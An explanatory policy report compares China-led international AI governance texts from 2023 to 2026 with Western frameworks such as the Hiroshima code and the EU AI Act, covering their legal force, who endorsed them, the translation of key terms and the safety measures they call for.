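# China-led international declarations on AI safety and governance: what they commit states to and how they compare with Western frameworks

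## Which declarations has China led, and how did they come about?

Since 2023 China has put forward a series of international texts on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence, of which five matter most. President Xi Jinping announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. Three more came from the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai: the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance in 2024, the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025 and a Chair's Statement in 2026. The fifth is a July 2026 treaty founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Together they cover AI safety, human control of AI systems, ethics, help for developing countries and each state's right to set its own AI policy.

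| Text | Date | Issued by | Occasion | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | 18 October 2023 | Chinese government | Third Belt and Road Forum, Beijing | To propose principles on which all countries could build AI governance |
| Shanghai Declaration | 4 July 2024 | World AI Conference | 2024 conference | To declare shared aims on AI development, safety and governance |
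| 2025 Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference | 2025 conference | To turn general principles into 13 fields of practical action |
| WAICO treaty | 16 July 2026 (signing) | The founding states | Ceremony in Shanghai on the eve of the 2026 conference | To set up an organisation for international cooperation on AI |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | 17 July 2026 | China, as chair | 2026 conference | To give the chair's account of the conference's position in 15 points |

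A text counts as China-led if the Chinese government issued it, or if it came from a conference that China hosts or a body that China sponsors. One borderline case is the statement from an AI forum that China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July 2026 for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies that includes the United States. The forum was APEC's own, and the statement sets out the aims of APEC's member economies (APEC, 2026), so it belongs with the texts that China and Western governments share.

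### From a speech in Beijing to a treaty in Shanghai

Xi announced the Initiative in his opening speech at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) within hours. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the text the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Initiative*. Some later copies are dated 20 October.

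The Initiative came when it did because ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and Chinese scientists were actively discussing the dangers of advanced AI. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces how their warnings reached officials, who consult academics on AI policy more than they consult company executives. The Initiative's statement that AI must always remain under human control echoed an ethical norm that a science ministry expert committee had written in 2021.

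China may also have had a diplomatic motive. Xi launched the initiative two weeks before Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they feared other countries would shut China out of international rule-making. Sheehan raises that fear to explain why China attended the summit and signed its declaration, but leaves open how much real concern about the risks also contributed. The same uncertainty applies to Xi's initiative.

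The next text came from Shanghai, which has hosted the World AI Conference since 2018. The conference is part trade fair and part scientific meeting, and Sheehan describes it as China's most high-profile annual AI gathering. At the 2024 conference, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Bowen Zhou, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, argued for urgently shifting research effort towards safety, while Wen Gao, another leading computer scientist, called human-level general AI a distant possibility. That year the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which gave China a yearly occasion for issuing diplomatic texts. By 2026 the guests included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, the UN secretary-general, and participants from more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026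 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

On 27 September 2024, between the first two Shanghai texts, the Chinese government issued a shorter plan of its own, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Capacity-building means help with training, infrastructure, data and institutions, so that a country can build, use and govern AI for itself. China evidently ranks this plan with the larger texts. In November 2025 it sent a UN commission on science and technology the plan, the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the 2025 Action Plan as a single file in Chinese and English (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025).

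The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more practical in tone than the two major texts before it. Its 13 headings start with the opportunities of AI and go on to power supply, data centres, open-source software, technical standards and the use of AI in public services. The tenth heading is safety.

Three documents came out over two days in July 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO treaty, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day, Xi told the conference that an idea from a year earlier had become a fact, as am730's *習近平世界人工智能大會發表主旨講話 「AI非某國獨奏應全球合作交響」* (2026) reported. The 2023 Initiative had ended by supporting talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is instead an independent organisation headquartered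 in Shanghai, which follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is not a UN agency.

The Chair's Statement appeared on 17 July. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other government departments released a second "action plan", on AI cooperation and development. *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》发布* (Wei and Yang, 2026) lists its eight lines of action, which run from data and computing power to ethics. The plan is a Chinese government programme and does not replace the conference's 2025 plan, though readers could conclude otherwise from a headline like Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026).

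### The kinds of document

The Initiative is a national proposal, which one government offers to others without needing their consent. Its points follow the words "we would like to suggest". It has a UN document number, A/78/565, because China's ambassador asked the secretary-general to circulate it. *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) passed it on "for your reference". The number does not mean that the UN agreed to the Initiative, and no vote took place.

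In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted A/RES/78/311, a resolution on capacity-building that China had proposed. China's plan of that September aims to carry it out. A General Assembly resolution requires the Assembly's agreement, by vote or by consensus, and has "RES" in its number. It expresses the view of the member states but, as a rule, places no legal duty on them.

The Shanghai Declaration came from a conference, and its official English version, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), ends without a list of names. The participants speak as "we", and some sentences begin "We agree", "We resolve" or "We decide", which sounds like the language of parties to an agreement. The 2025 Action Plan also came from the conference, but its sentences usually begin with the weaker "We need to".

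A chair's statement is even weaker evidence of agreement, because the host writes its own interpretation of the meeting's views and need not clear each line with the delegates. The 2026 statement uses phrases such as "The Conference noted" and "The Conference stressed". But the conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and ifeng's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026) carried the full Chinese text at 13:43 on the first day, so China must have drafted most or all of it in advance. Press coverage can obscure this by attributing the text to the attendees. *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (2026), from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, repeatedly credited the statement's points to "delegates" and "participants", and its headline presented them as endorsing the whole statement.

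Only a treaty is designed to create legal duties, and after signing one, a state must usually ratify it, or formally accept that the treaty binds it. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement in November 2026, nearly four months after the signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first founding member to do so.

### Two Chinese words, anquan and kekong

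Chinese normally uses one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) uses safety for the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security for the harm that threats in its surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car misreading the road because of poor sensors is a safety problem, while someone hacking into its software remotely is, at least initially, a security problem. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a turn towards crime and national security, but the usual Chinese translation would be the same for both names.

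The official translators of the Chinese texts therefore have to choose each time. Part 2 of the Shanghai Declaration opens like this in Chinese, with anquan twice:

> 我们高度重视人工智能的安全问题，特别是数据安全与隐私保护

The official English is:

> We attach great importance to AI safety, especially to data security and privacy protection

Here "security" is a natural choice, since "data security" is a fixed expression in English. Elsewhere the choice between "safety" and "security" looks more like chance. Three of the texts contain the same list of four qualities that AI should have, beginning with anquan. The English version of the 2023 Initiative has "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the 2024 and 2025 versions use "safety" for the first item. The capacity-building plan of September 2024 refers in Chinese to the ethical and anquan risks of AI, and the translators used both words in "ethics,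 safety and security". The 2026 Chair's Statement uses "security" for anquan in point 7 ("security risks") and "safe" in point 8 ("safe deployment").

The English version of the 2025 Action Plan looks forward to a "safe, and secure" digital future, but "secure" there translates kekao, which the translators rendered as "reliability" earlier in the same sentence. The English therefore seems to draw a distinction between safety and security that Chinese lacks. Counts of how often Chinese and Western texts mention "safety" partly reflect translators' decisions, and arguments that depend on that one English word need checking against the Chinese.

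The word anquan is also central to Chinese AI policy at home. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps which terms occur together in policy language from the United States, the EU and China. In its table of Chinese terms, anquan ranks first for links with other terms, ahead of "artificial intelligence", which occurs almost twice as often.

Analysts disagree about what officials mean by anquan (safety or security). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points to standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration, the same regulator that published the Initiative. The standards list 31 anquan risks that developers must guard against, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. On this reading, Western observers who take "AI safety" to refer to runaway systems are engaging in wishful thinking.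 Sheehan looks instead at a July 2024 decision of the Communist Party leadership. It calls for oversight of AI anquan in a passage on food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and deals with AI-generated content in a separate section, so the word must mean something close to protecting the public from large-scale danger.

Both readings are consistent with the documents they are based on, and the international texts allow either. The Shanghai Declaration's section on AI safety covers risk testing, hacking, terrorism, the theft of personal data and the manipulation of public opinion.

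Kekong (可控) means "able to be controlled" and is officially translated as "controllable", but the texts never define it, and the word doesn't specify who should have control. For years Chinese leaders said that AI should be anquan, reliable and controllable. In Sheehan's judgement, the context pointed more to national security and the state's own control over the technology than to the technical safety of AI systems. The phrase "under human control" is more specific because it at least identifies the controllers as humans. The 2026 Chair's Statement uses both terms. Under point 4, data should be controllable, and under point 7, AI must always remain under human control.

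### The Western texts for comparison

"Western frameworks" is shorthand for texts led by the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe. China accepted two of the texts listed here, the Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly resolution, so they also show what the two sides can agree on.

- The OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) are non-binding advice to governments from an organisation of mostly rich democracies.
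- The G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- The Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) is a British-led statement on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
- The General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (March 2024) was an American proposal.
- The EU AI Act (2024) is a binding law whose requirements grow stricter with the risk of the AI system.
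- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- Pax Silica (2025) is an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, which the EU has joined, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*.

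## Who has agreed to them, and what do they oblige anyone to do?

There is no record of any state signing a China-led text other than the treaty. The 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the 2025 Action Plan and the 2026 Chair's Statement create no legal duty for anyone, including China. Governments have shown support less formally, by attending the meeting where a text was released or by praising it later in a joint statement.

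### Signing, adopting and attending

China alone proposed the 2023 Initiative. On the day Xi announced it, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it a blueprint for international discussion and rule-making, but did not mention any approval from the foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum.

It is harder to tell who agreed to the Shanghai Declaration, because many of its sentences begin with "we" and accounts of its origin differ. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), the city released it. Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, described it as representing China's stance. Two months after its release, leaders at a China-Africa summit wrote that the World AI Conference had "adopted" it, which normally means the participants approved it.

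Governments probably did not approve the declaration. In the last paragraph of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office version, "we" look forward to "positive responses from governments", scientists and industry, which governments would be unlikely to write about a document they had just approved. If the participants adopted it informally, the published text doesn't identify them.

Cai (2024), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* that this openness draws in more countries and reduces the risk of rival blocs, because China's documents do not restrict cooperation to "membership". The drawback is that when a text has no members, outsiders have no list of governments whose conduct they can compare with it.

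The 2025 Action Plan is worded as a proposal. It uses the phrase "hereby put forward" and calls on "all parties" to act. Global Times (2025) counted it among "China's latest proposals on AI". *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, put attendance in Shanghai that year at more than 1,200 people from over 40 countries and regions. They included 12 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize and similar honours, but the presence of these scientists did not commit any government to anything.

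The 2026 conference had guests from more than 100 countries and international organisations, but only 29 countries had signed the WAICO treaty the day before. The comparison is rough because a government might agree with all of the Chair's Statement and still not want to join a new organisation. Still, it shows that China can collect signatures when it wants them, and that attendance figures are a poor guide to how many governments have agreed to something.

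### What a "welcome" commits a state to

Some governments endorsed the texts afterwards. Russia did so in a joint statement that Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on 16 May 2024, which the United Nations (2024) later circulated. In it, Russia "welcomes" the 2023 Initiative, and China in return welcomes Russia's proposal for AI governance guidelines.

In September 2024, a much larger group adopted a declaration by consensus at the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation in Beijing. The group included China, 53 African countries and the chair of the African Union Commission. China then circulated the declaration in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 September 2024 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2024). In paragraph 20 of the declaration, "the African side" welcomes the 2023 Initiative, and all the participants welcome the Shanghai Declaration.

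In diplomatic usage, a state that welcomes a text approves of it in general terms but does not promise to carry it out. When Russia and China welcomed each other's guidelines in a single sentence, neither agreed to follow the other's. The African leaders also welcomed an African declaration on AI from a forum in Rabat that June, without explaining how the three documents fit together.

Both statements also contain undertakings, which use the verb "agree" rather than "welcome". Russia and China agree to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology, coordinate their positions when international bodies discuss AI rules, and support each other's AI conferences. China and the African countries "agree to join hands to halt abuses of AI" through steps such as a national code of conduct and wider digital literacy. These promises are modest, though stronger than the statements' welcome of the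 Initiative, and they do not include carrying it out.

The *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in December 2025, says that France "attaches importance to and appreciates" China's Global Governance Initiative. That initiative is easy to confuse with the Global AI Governance Initiative, but it is a separate text about the United Nations and world order in general. In the same statement, China used identical words about France's preparations to chair the G7, a group to which China does not belong. France and China had already issued a joint statement on AI in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*.

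The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and much of Central Asia, had a good opportunity to endorse the 2025 Action Plan when they met in Tianjin five weeks after its release. They issued a declaration on AI and a general declaration with a passage on it, both translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In these passages, the leaders welcomed China's 2024 capacity-building plan but mentioned neither the 2025 Action Plan nor the 2023 Initiative. They also promised to enhance the "safety, controllability, reliability" and fairness of AI, four qualities that also appear in the Chinese texts.

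Endorsements are valuable to China even when they bind nobody. The Carnegie Endowment's *What FOCAC 2024 Reveals About the Future of China-Africa Relations* (2024) describes a series of Chinese global initiatives to set new norms in international affairs, and presents the Beijing summit as part of an effort to build alliances with African countries for that purpose. After the summit, China could cite the support of 53 African governments for what had begun as its own proposal.

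### Testing a commitment

How firmly a document commits a state depends on its precision as well as its legal force. Anyone can check whether a precise pledge has been kept, even a voluntary one, but no state could break a treaty that is vague enough. Five questions help distinguish a firm commitment from a statement of hope. The example wordings in the table do not come from the declarations.

| Question | Firm wording | Loose wording |
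|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "Each signatory government" | "The international community" |
| How strong is the verb? | "Shall", "will" | "Should", "is encouraged to" |
| What act does the text require? | "Test models for their ability to assist cyberattacks" | "Pay attention to risks" |
| By when? | "Before release", "by 1 January" | "In due course" |
| Who checks? | A named body that receives and publishes reports | Nobody |

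Point 10 of the 2025 Action Plan covers the governance of AI safety. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, every sentence in this point begins with "We need to", the plan's usual opening, and the first calls for "timely risk assessment of AI".

The plan uses "we" for whoever is to act, but does not define the word. Under point 1, AI development is the work of governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, social organisations and individual citizens. If point 10 refers to the same group, a ministry and a developer could each leave risk assessment to the other without departing from the text.

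"Need to" expresses necessity, which is weaker than a promise. The verbs that follow it differ in how much they require. To "implement secure development standards" would take real work, but a government could "explore" tiered management of AI by holding a seminar. A risk assessment could be a one-page checklist for a customer-service chatbot or months of tests on a frontier model, and point 10 doesn't specify which systems need one, which dangers it should cover, or what result should stop a release.

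"Timely" might mean before a model's release, after an accident, or once a year. No one checks compliance. Point 10 supports sharing information about AI risks but doesn't make any institution responsible for collecting it.

Point 9 of the same plan comes somewhat closer to a commitment. It calls for regular safety assessments of the AI systems that public bodies use in services such as healthcare, education and transport. This roughly establishes who should assess what, but not how often or who would check that the assessments continue. To pass all five parts, point 10 would have to say, for example, that each government will require developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous capabilities before release, starting on a fixed date, and to send the results to an agency that publishes them.

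In Jiemian's copy of the 2026 Chair's Statement, point 8 begins with the threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It then says that "global leading AI enterprises" should be prudent in research, give large language models "necessary guardrails", deploy frontier models safely and guard against systemic risks.

A leading AI company would recognise itself in that description, even without a list or a threshold. But a conference chair has no authority over companies, so "should" here is only advice. Only a government with jurisdiction over a developer could make it a rule, and point 8 does not call for any government to do so.

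The acts in point 8 are easier to picture than those in point 10, since guardrails on a language model are a known kind of engineering. But point 8 leaves each company to judge what is "necessary", so a company that already blocks some dangerous requests could say in good faith that it complies. The wording doesn't require a company to finish its safety work before deployment, which would be an obvious deadline, and no one has the task of checking whether it did.

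The next point is more strongly worded: AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, "must" operate with clear limits on their decisions and with ways to trace their behaviour. This wording places the obligation on the software. It is presumably meant for the companies that build or run the agents, but the text does not specify which, so developers and operators could easily blame each other after an accident.

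Yao (2026), in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, gives the Chair's Statement more credit. Yao, who heads the secretariat of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, sees in these passages a shift from general principles towards "more concrete objects and stages". Yao is right about the objects, since the Initiative had no passage on large language models, AI agents or power grids, but the passages still include no deadlines or inspection. Yao also defends some looseness, arguing that fixed rules cannot keep up with changing technology. This is a good reason to leave the details of a test open, but a weaker one for not saying who should run it.

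### Why governments issue texts that bind nobody

One reason is that a declaration can appear as soon as its host has finished drafting it, whereas WAICO took a year to get from a proposal to a signing ceremony. Another is that states with very different political systems can support a non-binding text, because none of them has to change a law. Companies and scientists can also join, which they normally cannot do with a treaty. The 2023 Initiative recommends "a gradual approach" and full respect for differences between countries' policies.

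Another, less flattering reason is that any host of a declaration earns a reputation for leadership without accepting any limit on its own behaviour. A sceptic would therefore give such texts little weight until someone acts on them.

The declarations can still have effects, most clearly through the United Nations. In 2023, the Initiative called for aid to developing countries and a narrower gap in AI capacity. China's capacity-building resolution of July 2024 took up the same aims with the backing of more than 140 countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so unlike the Initiative, it has the agreement of the UN's members.

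Later texts built on the resolution. The Initiative had claimed that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. When the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's leaders repeated this claim in Tianjin in 2025, they presented it as in line with the General Assembly resolution, which attached UN authority to a Chinese position. The 2026 Chair's Statement also urges countries to keep implementing the resolution. None of this obliges a state to spend money, but a government that disputes the claim now has to address these texts as well as a speech by Xi.

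Technical standards offer a second route. They are often voluntary at first, but a buyer can require them in a contract and a regulator can write them into law. In November 2023, about two weeks after Xi's announcement, Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, spoke at a meeting of the national cybersecurity standards committee. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, Gao proposed that the country's standards developers use the Initiative as a guiding framework, and also wanted to make it a key part of international exchanges. By August 2025, the American National Standards Institute had informed its members about the Action Plan's proposals in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). So people who write standards have read these texts, but a standard that took its requirements from one of them would be much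 better evidence of influence.

The third route is wording that passes from one document to the next. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* traces the "people-centered approach" in the WAICO treaty to the 2023 Initiative, but Western governments use nearly the same phrase. Canada and France called for "human-centred" AI in 2024. The treaty's principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefit" is a better example. It also appears in the Initiative and is a stock formula of Chinese diplomacy, so its presence in a treaty that 29 countries signed is harder to explain as coincidence.

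Russia has taken up more pointed language from the Initiative, which opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. China and Russia's joint statement of May 2024 contains the same two terms. The two presidents returned to related themes in 2025, when they stressed national sovereignty and a central role for the UN, according to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025). TASS reported their next statement, in May 2026, under the title *Russia, China oppose use of AI by individual countries to maintain dominance*. Reusing agreed phrases saves negotiators time, because officials who have accepted a sentence once can accept it again without asking their capital. It also makes it awkward for a government to take the opposite position later.

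Critics of China worry about the texts because they expect them to have influence. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, warns in *China-Africa Cooperation* that China used the 2024 summit to advance its own norms of digital governance, with risks for human rights. Cai is much more sympathetic but less impressed by the results so far, and writes that China has long been behind in building international mechanisms and has lacked platforms for carrying out its proposals.

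Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a Fudan team, finds that global AI governance has been moving from principles to institutions and projects since the Action Plan. Its examples include a UN scientific panel of 40 experts and a UN dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Action Plan supported both, but UN members had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, ten months before the plan appeared, so the plan cannot have caused that decision. The resolution on capacity-building, which China drafted and put forward, is much stronger evidence of Chinese influence.

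### Western declarations are mostly non-binding too

International texts on AI usually have weak legal force. The main exceptions among the Western-led ones are the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. The Bletchley Declaration creates no more legal duties than the Shanghai Declaration. At the General Assembly, the American and Chinese resolutions both leave out military uses and combine warnings about AI with praise for its benefits (Fortune, 2024). The American text describes AI governance as "an evolving area" that needs more discussion.

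The five-part test gives similar results for a small Western example, the joint declaration on AI that Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron issued in September 2024 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024). The two governments "will increase the coordination" of their actions, as Canada prepared to chair the G7 and France to host an AI summit in 2025. The actors are clear and "will" is a firm verb, but "coordination" is nearly as vague as anything in the Action Plan, and the passage doesn't provide for anyone to check on it.

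Unlike the four Chinese texts, many Western-led texts have a list of signatories. China and 27 other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, and China Daily (2025) reported that leaders and senior representatives from more than 30 countries signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. A signature on a non-binding text has no legal effect, but it lets a journalist or a rival government ask a particular state why it has not done what it said it would. For the Shanghai Declaration, they could reasonably ask only China's government.

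## What safety measures do they call for?

The China-led texts call for testing AI systems according to their risk, managing riskier systems more strictly, keeping records of what systems do, sharing warnings, preparing for emergencies, securing data, and acting jointly against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. The 2026 Chair's Statement adds guardrails for frontier models and limits on AI agents. Western texts contain most of the same measures but specify in much more detail who should do what.

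### From one safety point to four

The 2023 Initiative puts most of its technical safety measures in one paragraph. In the English copy that China later sent to UNCTAD, that paragraph calls for a testing system "based on AI risk levels", "tiered and category-based management", and AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It also calls on developers ("R&D entities") to make AI easier to explain and predict. Separate paragraphs cover personal data and terrorists' use of AI.

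The Shanghai Declaration devotes one of its five sections to safety and puts data security and privacy first. In the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office version, the declaration encourages countries to set up risk-level testing "in light of their national conditions", along with "self-discipline norms" for industry. China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 takes a more international approach and supports risk assessment frameworks under the UN that would work across borders.

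The 2025 Action Plan covers safety mainly in point 10 of 13, while the 2026 Chair's Statement gives points 7 to 10 of its 15 to security risks. But those four points total only about 210 words in English, compared with about 160 for point 10 of the Action Plan. The Action Plan also has safety measures under other headings, including guidelines for open-source communities (point 5) and platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments (point 12).

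The content changed more than the amount of text:

| Measure | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Shanghai Declaration | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | Yes | Yes, by each country | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Management by tier and category | "Carry out" | Not mentioned | "Explore" | "Explore" |
| Traceability | Of AI technologies | Of AI technologies | Of AI services | Of data and AI agents' behaviour |
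| Information sharing | Best practices | Testing and regulatory practices | Threats and best practices | Best practices |
| Emergency response | "Rapid and effective response" | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, including on a global scale |
| Data security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Yes | Yes | Misuse in general | Yes |
| Guardrails on frontier models | No | No | No | Yes |
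| Limits on AI agents | No | No | No | Yes |

The latest text, the statement in Jiemian, surprisingly does not call for testing, though all three earlier texts did. It calls instead for "technical monitoring" and "risk warning", which sound like ways of watching systems already in use. China has probably not turned against testing, because a company could hardly "ensure the safe deployment of frontier models" without it. But the most recent text with a clause on testing is the 2025 plan.

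The wording on tiers has also weakened. In 2023 China suggested that countries "carry out" tiered management, but since 2025 the texts have suggested only that they "explore" it.

### The Hiroshima code and the EU rules

The closest Western counterpart to these clauses is the G7's 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a system, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which organisations report publicly on how they follow the code.

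The EU AI Act is binding law, so it would be fairer to compare it with China's domestic AI regulations than with the declarations. The Act is still useful here because it shows how legislators write the same measures as legal duties. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, apply to models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure.

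*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

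| Question | China's 2025 and 2026 texts | Hiroshima code | EU rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | Unclear, except for AI in public services | Developers, with independent outside testers | Developers, usually with independent outside evaluators |
| Which risks do they name? | Threats to infrastructure, misuse by terrorists and criminals, poor data security | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-copying models and others | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and others |
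| Is there a threshold? | No | No | Yes, based on computing power used in training |
| What must developers report? | Nothing specific | Test results and limitations, to the public; incidents, to other developers and authorities | A safety report by the time of release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| What happens on failure? | Nothing | Nothing | Orders to correct the problem, fines or restrictions on sale |

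### Testing and risk tiers

Testing by risk level means sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do and testing the more dangerous ones more thoroughly. One method is red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave.

Some EU rules judge an AI system's risk by what people use it for, and others by what it can do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for uses of AI. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classes others, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

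The Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to define measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. For example, a developer could set a tier at the point where a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. If tests put a new model too close to that point, the developer would have to add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it. Developers write the tiers themselves, which is a weakness, but they have to justify them to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models.

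In the Chinese phrase for management by category and tier, fenlei fenji guanli (分类分级管理), "category" suggests types of system or use and "tier" suggests degrees of danger, but none of the texts gives an example of either. A country could follow the Chinese advice by copying the EU's risk levels or by sorting AI by industry.

The EU also has a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models based on their capabilities. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated. It was still in the law in late July.

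The 2026 Chair's Statement instead refers to "frontier models" and "global leading AI enterprises". Those terms will not go out of date in the same way, but a company just behind the leaders could reasonably claim that the advice does not apply to it.

The Hiroshima code has no threshold either, but it is much clearer about testing. It calls on developers to test their systems internally and have independent outsiders test them, at several stages and particularly before release. The dangers it lists for them to look for include help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

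None of the Chinese texts mentions those weapons or self-copying models. They mention hacking, disinformation, data theft and threats to infrastructure, but focus most consistently on who might misuse AI. A tester who wants to protect the public from terrorists still has to decide which AI abilities would be useful to a terrorist, and the G7 list outlines them.

The official English also makes the 2025 plan sound slightly more technical than it is. The "timely risk assessment" in point 10 translates yanpan (研判), which means studying a situation and reaching a judgement, something officials could do without testing any systems. The term for testing and evaluation (测试评估) appears in the next sentence, which calls for a "risk testing and evaluation system".

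The 2025 plan proposes that countries recognise each other's safety assessments, which would let a developer test a model once and use the results in several markets. This would be difficult between China and the United States because regulators would have to agree on test methods and trust foreign laboratories. The 2026 statement replaced the proposal with "mutual recognition of standards", which is probably easier because two countries can recognise a standard without accepting each other's test results.

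### Tracing, warnings and emergencies

Traceability means keeping records that let someone work out how an accident happened. The 2025 plan applies it to AI services, whose providers could log which version of a model gave each answer. The 2026 statement applies it to agents, for which a useful log would include the files they opened, the websites they contacted and the commands they ran. The G7 code applies it to the data and decisions that went into building a system.

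Such records can threaten privacy. The 2025 plan presents traceability as a way to prevent misuse, and traceability would probably do this best if the records identified users. The Hiroshima code recommends hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, but says these need not contain information about the user. The Action Plan commits generally to protecting personal information, but sets no similar limit on what providers should record.

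The Chinese version of the 2025 plan refers to the sharing of threat information (weixie xinxi gongxiang, 威胁信息共享), which is more precise than "the sharing of information" in the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Cybersecurity teams routinely share threat information. If one AI developer found that a trick made models write malicious software, it could warn the others before criminals learned of it.

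The EU rules on reporting incidents are far stricter. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events behind it, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Hiroshima code also encourages developers to report incidents, but sets no deadlines.

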